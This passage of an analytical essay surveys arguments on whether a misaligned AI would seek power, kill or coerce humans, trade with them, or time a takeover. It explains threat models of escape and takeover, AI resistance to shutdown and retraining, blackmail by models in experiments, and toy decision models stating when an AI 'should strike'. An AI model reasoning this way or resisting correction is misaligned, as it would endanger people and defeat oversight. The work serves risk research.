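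A 2026 essay in Human Progress on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, answers the argument more directly. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate, because its goal extends no further than the game, or even the next move. The essay recommends giving every AI time-limited goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to further instructions. Developers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero.

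Omohundro could accept most of this, since he expected the drives he described to appear only where designers did nothing to counter them, so the disagreement is about engineering. A penalty for resistance gives an AI a reason to obey only while people can enforce it, and an AI capable of taking over might be able to stop them from enforcing it. Limiting the AI's goal is more promising, because an AI that cares only about what happens while it is running loses nothing by stopping. But people want AI systems to complete long projects, and it is an open question whether training can produce a system that works hard on a project for months and is content to abandon it when asked.

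Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) similarly objects that an algorithm's goal means nothing outside the search space its designers have defined. This is true of a program that can only move chess pieces, but Karnofsky's example is an assistant told to buy a great television at a great price. With a web browser, it can write to sellers, make phone calls and run code, so its possible moves already include deceiving a seller or exploiting a security flaw. The more developers let a system do, the less protection its search space provides. The fear is about future systems, however. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that this year's International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though it also mentions recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

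Gallow's critique applies to future systems as well. He separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that power would be useful to an AI that had it, and that pursuing power would be rational for the AI. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build up resources first, because that would delay the milk.

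To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible ones. If she has n options and we can say nothing about which she will prefer, the probability that she chooses any given one is 1/n. An option counts as a convergent means if she is more likely than that to choose it. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or technology, and concludes that convergence at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

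The bias towards preserving desires is a bigger concession than it looks, because an AI that tries to preserve its desires has some reason to resist anyone who would retrain it. Random desires are also a poor model of a trained AI's desires, as Gallow partly acknowledges. Training could make an AI safer than one with random desires by teaching it to care about its assigned task, or more dangerous by rewarding ambition.

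*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by assuming nothing about how likely each goal is. If an agent has to persist to pursue its goal, then people's power to override it is a disadvantage to it, whatever the goal is. But the paper concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict what the agent will do. An AI that expected people to leave it alone would have little to gain from disarming them.

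Tarsney defends part of the original thesis against Gallow and against Thorstad (2024), whose *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticizes several attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents will seek power. In Tarsney's framework, an agent in situation t has a set of available prospects, each a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The value of the situation, u(t), is the expected utility of the best prospect in the set. If one situation offers every prospect that another does and some more, it is at least as good for every possible goal, because adding prospects cannot lower the expected utility of the best one.

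In most real choices, we can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A fortune makes some things possible and a seat in parliament makes others possible. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence often predicts little. Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best. The prediction is thus most useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents that people who hold the view fear. But it doesn't account for what such an agent might lose by seeking that power.

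In his later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad asks how much power an AI would seek and how much it would harm others to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that to predict catastrophe, we must show that an AI would pursue power so far that it permanently disempowered humanity. Slight misalignment is not enough, since an AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

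Thorstad doubts that training errors would be so large. Russell imagined an AI that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gave everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused, and gave the correct moral reasons. He also notes that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal involves an error nearly as large as the argument requires, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys when it should have opened chests.

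Thorstad's test is weak evidence about what an AI would do, because an AI that knows what is right may not act on it. Soares points out that chatbots correctly say a user with symptoms of psychosis should be told to get some sleep, but have encouraged delusions in actual conversations. He adds that we would expect helpful behaviour in training whether AIs care about the right things or about strange things that happen to overlap with them, though this also limits what he can infer from that behaviour. Thorstad has identified the premise that most needs support, which is that a capable AI's concern for people would be too weak to restrain it. If that concern were too weak, and the AI had lasting goals and a good chance of winning, there would be a strong case for expecting it to take power from people.

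### RAND and the last survivors

An AI with a reason to remove people as a threat would still need a further reason to kill the last of them. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives some idea of how much more it would have to do to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

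The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead. A pandemic was a plausible threat that they could not rule out, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but deliberate warming with much more powerful greenhouse gases could. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis.

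Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. According to the report, extinction would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

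Intent was therefore one of the requirements, but the AI would not have to want extinction for its own sake. It could adopt extinction as an instrumental goal if it thought that any survivors would eventually cause trouble. But removing a threat would rarely require killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would end organized resistance, and the survivors would be unable to build a rival AI for a long time. RAND found that to cause extinction, an AI would then have to take further action against isolated groups. This would be the most difficult part, and the AI would have the least to gain from it.

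*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, criticises the RAND team for trying to guess which weapons a far more intelligent agent would use and for considering only three. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, "if desired".

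The Rotterdam example fits the objection at least as well as the reply. Germany wanted the Netherlands to submit, and it achieved this without killing everyone. The reply shows how an AI could make extinction much easier, but the words "if desired" don't explain why the AI would want extinction once it had control. One possible reason is the small yearly risk that survivors would build a rival, though an AI that ruled them might be able to prevent that by watching them.

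Even if an AI had no strategic need to kill everyone, everyone could still die as a side effect of its actions. The RAND report warns that a small and impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so people might die out even if the AI ignored them. The AI's expansion could also kill them, because it might run its industry at a temperature that suited machines but not people. The report argues that nobody could heat the Earth enough to cause extinction unintentionally, since whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers, but an AI that had already taken control would have nobody to hide from.

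The RAND team did not study that possibility, which depends heavily on the AI's goal. An AI trying to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more land and energy, because the digits never run out, and it would leave some for people only if it had a reason to. An AI with a more limited goal might stop expanding while plenty of farmland was left.

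## The view that threats, trade or avoidance would serve an AI better than killing

An AI that kills only as a means has no reason to kill if something that takes fewer resources would serve its goal as well. People who take this view can accept that a misaligned AI would want power and care nothing for human life, but they doubt that killing everyone would often be the best way for it to get what it wanted. An attack takes a lot of resources and might fail, and even a successful one destroys things the AI could have used, including the people who run the power stations. The AI could instead threaten those people, trade with them or keep out of their way.

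### Wolves, jellyfish and plankton

Animals with conflicting interests and very unequal strength seldom exterminate each other. Most settle into a stable equilibrium. One is mutualism, in which both sides gain. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. Another equilibrium is avoidance. Jellyfish sting swimmers, but swimming somewhere else is easier than ridding the sea of jellyfish. The most common equilibrium is indifference, which is how people treat nearly all plankton.

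A very capable AI could kill people more easily than a weak one could, but it could also more easily avoid them or cooperate with them. If it needed electricity, it might seize the grid, or it might invent a better source of energy and leave the grid to us. We cannot predict its choice from its capability alone, because that choice depends on which option is easier. Extermination also tends to become harder and riskier as it nears completion, since desperate survivors hide and retaliate. Some people compare humans facing such an AI to ants, which we do not trade with. But one large obstacle to using ants for work such as inspecting narrow pipes is that we cannot explain the job to them or agree on payment, and an AI could discuss both with us.

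But indifference has often been deadly. People have driven many rainforest plants and animals to extinction by clearing the forest, without wishing them any harm. The many peaceful relationships in nature are also weak evidence for this argument, because most pairs of species have little to fight over. People and an AI might want the same land, electricity and computer chips, and people might be able to switch the AI off. A better comparison is with wild animals that eat livestock or live where farmers want to plant crops, and many of them have fared badly.

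Domestication might also be a form of mutualism. An AI that kept humans because they were useful, much as humans keep cattle, would have a reason not to exterminate them, but humans would have lost control of their future. The argument from equilibria is therefore more reassuring about omnicide than about disempowerment.

### When killing pays

Suppose an AI wants some prize, such as control of the world's industry, and would get it with probability s if it spares people and probability k if it kills them. Killing them would also shrink the prize by a fraction d, because they were doing useful work or because the attack wrecks machinery. The AI's expected share of the original prize is then s if it spares people and k(1 − d) if it kills them, so it does better by killing only if d is less than 1 − s/k.

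The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation of the AI | Chance of success if it spares people | Chance of success if it kills them | Share of the prize lost by killing | Value of killing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs many human workers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | Spare |
| Has automated most of their work | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 | Kill |
| Has automated most of their work and is much stronger | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.86 | Spare |
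| Is much stronger and hardly needs people | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.005 | 0.955 | Kill |

The AI's choice changes three times as it develops. Automation lowers d, so the AI loses less when people die. Greater strength narrows the gap between s and k, because people become less able to interfere and the AI gains less by killing them. At first, the AI spares people if their deaths would lose it more than a sixth of the prize. Once it is much stronger, a loss of slightly over 1 per cent is enough for it to spare them. Whether it kills them depends on whether its need for people shrinks faster than the threat they pose, which the calculation does not settle.

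The share d can be negative. People use farmland and electricity, and if these are worth more to the AI than anything people do for it, killing people increases the prize. Killing would then be the better choice even if sparing them were just as likely to succeed. However, s stands for the best substitute available to the AI, so another workable alternative to killing can raise s, which would favor sparing people, but cannot lower it.

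For an omnicidal person, the deaths are the prize. Sparing people is worth nothing to him, and neither automation nor greater strength changes that.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel points out that much of the value of a conquered region lay in its population, so a conqueror who killed everyone would have lost much of what he came for. He suggests that an AI might have no such reason for restraint.

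### Threatening to kill everyone

Coercion looks like a good substitute for killing, because if people give in, the AI gets what it wants and keeps its workers. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a government that discovers the AI systems in its data centres are misaligned and prepares to destroy the buildings. The systems then demonstrate that they could kill most of the country's citizens with a biological weapon. Shulman says such an AI would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". It might demand only that people leave it alone while it built robots and factories that could survive without human help, and promise to treat people well afterwards.

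Patel objects that a government should prefer the deaths of most of its people to losing power completely, since the AI is obviously working towards a takeover. Shulman replies that leaders would have to choose between certain death now and a promise that might be true, with no good way to check it. He does not think the threat would be enough for a takeover by itself, but it could deter many countermeasures.

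An AI could also treat different people differently. In one of Shulman's scenarios, it attacks, killing those who resist and protecting those who surrender, to show everyone that surrender is safer. It might threaten individual leaders whose movements it had learned by hacking, or blackmail them, as language models have tried to do to fictional executives in experiments. It could offer advanced technology to governments that had fallen behind in AI, in return for workers and data centres, and warn each government that if it refused, another country would accept. Patel hopes that no government would be stupid enough to take this bargain, but adds that the AI might pretend to be a human group.

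Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. The conquistadors were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone, so they allied with peoples who already resented it. These allies made up the overwhelming majority of the invading force, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. An AI that followed this example would need many people alive, at least until it had won. The precedent supports the view that killing everyone would be a poor opening move, but it gives little reason to think the AI's human allies would be safe afterwards.

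A threat works only if people believe that the AI could carry it out and would be willing to. An AI whose data centres depend on human electricians would soon lose power if it killed them all, so people would have reason to doubt that it was willing. Shulman agrees that dependence on human supply chains would be a weakness for an AI that revealed itself early, when its large data centres would also be easy to find.

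Shulman expects mutual destruction to deter an AI much less once it has equipment that could rebuild industry without human help. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of an AI during training, so the goals that emerge may give little weight to the survival of any particular copy. A few copies in a remote place with that equipment might be enough to keep pursuing those goals. Shulman warns that such equipment would require extremely advanced technology, because making computer chips now takes an enormous supply chain.

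This creates a problem for the idea that threats would replace killing. As d falls, the AI's threat becomes more believable, because carrying it out would harm the AI less, but the AI also has less to gain from keeping people alive to obey it. An AI that depends on people may therefore be unable to frighten them into obeying, and one that no longer needs them may not care much whether they give in.

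For threats to work, people must also believe that obedience would save them. If they expect to die anyway, they lose nothing by fighting, and the AI can't deter them, just as a government can't deter an attacker who intends to die. An AI that relies on threats therefore has a reason to keep its promises, at least while it expects to make more of them. It also has a reason to avoid omnicide, because killing everyone would leave it no one to threaten. But it could destroy a city to prove that it was serious and still have billions of people to threaten.

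Even an AI that would much rather be obeyed than kill could end up killing on a vast scale. Suppose it threatens ten governments, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one did, the AI would have to carry out part of the threat or let the others see that it was bluffing. These figures are invented, but anyone who threatens many parties at once faces the same problem. A government might also refuse because it wrongly thought the AI was bluffing. Shulman thinks that if several AIs were competing for power, poor coordination could draw them into conflicts that were destructive for all of them.

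### Why rational enemies fight

War is wasteful for human governments too, so scholars of war have long thought about this problem. In an interview published by IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, one of them says that scholars used to look for the desire behind a war, such as Hitler's wish to expand his empire in Eastern Europe, but many now regard war as a failure of bargaining. The two sides must still disagree about something, but that alone doesn't explain why they fight instead of making a deal.

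Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this idea to AI. Suppose two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, one side wins with probability p, the war destroys a share c of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. That side expects p(1 − c) from fighting and the other expects (1 − p)(1 − c). Together they expect 1 − c, which is less than the whole pot, so there is always a peaceful division that both prefer. If each side has an even chance and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and both would do better with any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4.

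In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might fight instead of reaching a deal. They may have private information about their own strength, be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or want something they cannot divide. Goldstein thinks the first two problems would be especially serious between people and AI.

Disagreement about who would win can leave no deal that satisfies both sides. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance and people think they have a 50 per cent chance, the AI will demand at least 0.64 of the pot and people at least 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole pot. Human rivals often know each other's weapons and have fought before, but nobody has any experience of a war against AI. The usual tests of AI systems don't help much, because the share of questions a system answers correctly doesn't translate into its chance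 of victory. Goldstein also expects some leaders to assume that an AI will always be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. And both sides would have an incentive to bluff, as governments do.

Better information would not be enough to prevent war if one side were quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people and an AI are dividing ten years of resources, each year's worth 1, and either side can start a single decisive war that destroys 20 per cent of whatever remains. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first year and an 80 per cent chance after that. If people attack at once, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6. If they wait, the AI can let them have everything in the first year, but from then on it has no reason to settle for less than 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, a year, which leaves them 0.36. The most they can expect from peace is therefore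 1 + (9 × 0.36), or 4.24, so they do better to attack immediately. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

Both people and the AI would do better than in war if people kept 60 per cent every year. People would get 6 and the AI would get 4, compared with the 5.6 and 2.4 they could expect from war. But the AI would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and people could not hold it to that promise. These figures are also invented, but Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such a shift in power. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may one day improve themselves. He cites research suggesting that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, because the weakening side has less time to find another solution.

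Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and so do people if they let it improve itself. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the hill can use it to take the rest. Although an off switch either works or it doesn't, the two sides could divide control over its use, for instance by requiring several governments to agree before anyone pressed it. Off switches therefore need not be an example of Fearon's third reason, that some issues can't be divided. The difficulty would be making an AI that had grown stronger honour the arrangement.

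None of this implies that a war would kill everyone. Human enemies often limit their wars, and Goldstein explains how with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching the choice it thinks the other is more likely to make. Keeping a war limited takes some shared expectation about where the fighting will stop, not just peaceful intentions.

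People get these expectations from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that both sides can recognize without discussing them, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians or between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Such limits work best when each side could answer a violation in kind. For example, an army has a reason to spare the enemy's cities if the enemy could attack its own side's cities in return.

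An AI might have no civilians or cities, and it might be immune to biological weapons. Its data centres might be in human cities, so that people could not attack them without killing their own citizens. Goldstein therefore fears that a war against AI would escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it. This is one of the best reasons to doubt that an instrumental motive protects people. An AI with nothing to gain from mass death might still help to cause it, because neither side could find a point at which to stop.

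Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* models AI systems with roughly human-level power and excludes those so strong that they would lose almost nothing by fighting people. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong thinks this leaves out the main danger. The reader compares AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate, and considers bargaining with humans a small part of the survival problem ants face. Unlike a hurricane, a superhuman AI could negotiate if it wanted to, but the objection is right about bargaining power, because people can demand a share of what is at stake only if they can do some damage or offer something useful.

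### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law would push people and misaligned AIs into conflict. Under that law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal has strong commercial reasons to delete or retrain it, and if the AI resists, the police and the government will help the company. The company gains from the shutdown, but if the AI retaliates, it might harm everybody.

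In their game, each side can attack or leave the other alone. The numbers matter only in relation to one another.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

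In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an attack by the AI includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would try to defeat the other permanently, because a partly defeated enemy could strike back. An AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to switch it off would soon face everyone else. But permanent defeat need not mean death. A bloodless takeover and the killing of every human being are the same move in the game, so it can explain why an AI might attack humanity but not how many people it would kill.

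Salib and Goldstein reject one obvious remedy, giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, because it is fragile. People could still make AIs work for human ends, but a peaceful AI would get 1,500 instead of nothing, and people would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would then do better to obey than to rebel. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people would still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, so there would not be enough for both. The AI would also suspect people of planning to withdraw a right that cost them money.

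Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if the AI broke it, there might be no courts and no humans left to sue. But small contracts are enforceable. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. An attack would end the trade, so both sides would have a continuing reason to keep the peace.

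This attractive argument proves less than Salib and Goldstein claim. They write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But on their own figures, a side that expects an attack does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The contracts add a peaceful equilibrium alongside the violent one. If the future trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If the trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. Trade makes peace easier to keep, but it does not remove the fears about strength and broken promises that Goldstein describes in his other paper.

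The argument also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might discount its future much more heavily than this. But computers can trade very quickly, so thousands of exchanges might not take long.

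Above all, people must go on having something to sell. An AI could buy their land and machines instead of fighting for them, but once it had bought what it wanted, peace would depend on human labour being worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein think it might be for a long time, even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or repair 10 machines, while a person can design one chip or repair one machine. The AI gives up 10 designs for every machine it repairs, but the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does the repairs and the AI gives, say, five designs in return for each.

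This shows that both sides can gain from trade while both exist, but not that the AI would want to keep people alive. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but farmers had less and less reason to feed them. If a repair robot used less land and energy than a person, the AI might prefer the robot. In the earlier calculation, trade protects people by raising d, and automation lowers it again. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would fail if human labour became worthless, and that the strongest AIs might need nothing from people.

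They also mention a rougher way to raise d. People could build a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over, like the Soviet system designed to launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders were dead. This might deter an AI that wanted the resources, but the system could go off by mistake, and the AI would have a strong motive to disable it first.

Evidence from human history favours trade, though not conclusively. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other than in other cities. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a review of studies on trade and war, about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the reverse. But in all these cases both sides were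 human, and neither could expect to do without the other's work entirely any time soon, so the findings are most relevant while AIs still depend on people.

### Buying off a misaligned AI

Legislatures might take years to give AIs any rights. In the meantime, a developer could promise an AI some computing power for its own purposes if the AI admitted to having unintended goals and let the developer retrain or replace it. The AI would give up its chance of a takeover in exchange for part of what it wanted.

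Whether an AI would accept a deal depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed in taking over. Suppose it thinks an attempt would have a 5 per cent chance of success and that failure would gain it nothing. People offer it 10 per cent of the prize, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will keep their word. The offer is then worth 8 per cent of the prize (0.1 × 0.8), more than the 5 per cent it could expect from rebelling. If it thought its chance of success was 60 per cent, people would have to offer it at least 75 per cent of the prize. An AI that is still weak would therefore accept a smaller share, but at that stage people have less need to bargain with it.

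Threats, trade and avoidance are also easier if the AI's goal is modest. An AI that wanted to finish one long calculation might get almost everything it cared about from a single data centre. One that wanted as many digits of pi as possible would value each extra data centre about as much as the last, so a small share of them would give it only a small part of what it wanted.

The AI's main difficulty would be knowing whether to believe the offer. Its developers control much of what it sees, and they might invent a generous offer to test whether it was misaligned, then delete the AI once it confessed. Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law an owner can break any promise to an AI and take whatever the AI has earned. A developer might make its promise more credible by giving the payment to an independent trustee, but the AI would have to trust the trustee too.

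People would also have reasons for doubt. If they paid AIs not to attack, a harmless AI would have an incentive to look dangerous, and a dangerous one could use the payment to prepare for a later attack. Contract and property rights have a similar weakness. An AI that bought enough robots and power stations would no longer need its trading partners, so the bargain meant to make killing unprofitable would have helped to lower d.

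Goldstein (2025) makes bolder proposals. People could limit how quickly AI systems improve, so that a deal would continue to suit both sides. They could give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, to create the kind of border that has helped human enemies limit their wars. They could also announce in advance which computer cluster they would destroy in retaliation for the destruction of each human city. These measures address real causes of war, but some have conflicting effects. A territory gives the AI something to lose and a border to respect, but also a place to build an economy that doesn't need people.

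A deal with one AI might not bind its successors, and one company's promise would not bind governments or rival companies. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year would have little use for a payment due in ten years, and might decide to act before it was replaced.

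## Whether an AI would wait or strike early

A misaligned AI with a reason to seize power need not try immediately. If it tried and failed, people would probably delete it, leaving nothing to pursue its goal. If it instead did its job and caused no trouble, it might be in a much stronger position a few years later.

A man who wants everyone dead because he hates people and an AI that would kill them only as a means to another goal would both do better to wait until they could succeed. But if an attack killed a billion people and then failed, the man would have got part of what he wanted. The AI would have gained nothing, and it might have destroyed power stations and factories it had hoped to use.

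### Letting people build the machines

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman contrasts an early takeover with a late one. In the early case, the AI is very intelligent but controls little physical equipment, and people can still destroy its data centres. It would have to rely on hacking and other methods that take knowledge rather than machinery, and on threats and bargains. In the late case, the AI does nothing openly hostile while people build chip factories, robots and automated weapons for it to run. Eventually a government's largely automated military disobeys an order, and by then people have nothing left to fight with.

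Shulman thinks distrust between countries could lead people to build such a military. A government with a lead of a year or two could safely hold back, but once its rivals came close, each would fear being helpless against the others. Even without an army, a large robot industry run by AI would be dangerous enough.

A late takeover might involve hardly any killing, because nobody could resist effectively. An early one is likely to kill more people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from an AI safety organization, predicts that less powerful AIs would kill a larger share of people because they would be less confident of winning without doing so.

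How much an AI loses by waiting depends on how far into the future its goal extends. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an AI called Agent-5 that wants to expand into space. By December 2027 it has enough influence to attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It decides to wait, because starting to colonize space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach, while a failed coup might lose it all of them.

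### Reasons to hurry

Shulman still expects some AIs to act early, because a newer generation might replace them or people might discover their intentions while they waited. Retraining could be as bad for an AI's goal as deletion, since the retrained system might have a different goal. A rival AI might also take over first, or become strong enough to stop others from doing so. Some goals also lose their value with delay. For example, an AI trying to win this year's chess championship would gain nothing from controlling the world in 2040.

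Newer models now overtake older ones quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, GPT-4 led its index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

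Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a model has left to act, however, because a company can keep selling a model after it has been overtaken, or withdraw it and keep a copy in storage. The fictional company in *AI 2027* still uses the obsolete Agent-2 to monitor its newer systems because that model is cheap to run, and in one of the two endings it restarts Agent-3 after shutting down Agent-4.

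Yet an AI that newer AIs have overtaken may have reason to strike early even if nobody plans to shut it down. Its chance of taking over depends on how it compares with whatever is guarding against it, and the newer AIs may be better guards. It could keep running for years and still lose that chance entirely.

Whether an AI would mind being replaced also depends on what its successor would want. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an online essay, suggests that AI systems might see their successors as good proxies for their own goals, but argues that they would be wrong to. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it, so replacement increases its power. It therefore does not try to escape from its data centre, where people keep trusting it with more responsibility. The scenario acknowledges that this may be harder than it looks. An AI that could not work out how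 to pass on its goals would have a reason to escape early.

### What two more years are worth

Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of success if it strikes now and a 0.8 chance if it strikes in two years. It values success at 1, and it values both failure and being replaced by its developers before it strikes at 0. If the chance of replacement is q each year, the expected value of waiting is 0.8(1 − q)², because the AI must avoid replacement in both years to make the later attempt.

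If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced each year, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7², or 0.39, and it should wait. If the chance is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.4², or 0.13, and it should strike now. The two choices are equally good at 50 per cent.

The AI should accept a guaranteed share in return for peace if the share is worth more to it than either striking or waiting. The table assumes that half the prize is worth half as much to the AI as the whole prize, and all the figures are invented.

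| Yearly chance of replacement | Value of striking now | Value of waiting two years | Guaranteed share the AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.20 | 0.65 | More than 65 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 0.20 | 0.39 | More than 39 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 | 0.20 | More than 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 0.20 | 0.13 | More than 20 per cent |

Pressure to replace the AI makes it more likely to attack, but also willing to accept a smaller offer. An AI that faced a 60 per cent chance of replacement each year would accept an offer of 25 per cent, while one that faced a 30 per cent chance would reject it and wait. The worst policy for the developer would be to threaten quick replacement and offer nothing.

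Waiting becomes much more attractive if the AI expects its successor to give it some of what it wants. At a 60 per cent yearly chance of replacement, the probability of being replaced within two years is 0.84. Suppose the successor would have a 0.8 chance of taking over and would then give the first AI half of what it wanted. Waiting is now worth 0.13 + (0.84 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.46, which is more than twice the value of striking. Waiting is the better choice as long as the successor would deliver more than about 11 per cent of what the first AI wanted.

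*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model that seems to favour haste much more strongly. The AI earns a reward r in each period that it runs, and people shut it down with probability p per period. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it always cooperates, it can expect r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes over at once, it loses C in the fight, for a total of γr/(1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover 99r − C, so the AI should attack unless it would lose more than about 49 periods' reward in the fight.

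But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI's situation never changes, so if attacking is ever worthwhile in this model, it is worthwhile immediately. If an attack could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success to prefer attacking to permanent cooperation, even if carrying out the attack caused it no losses. And if its chances were improving, it might prefer to wait even when they were already above that level.

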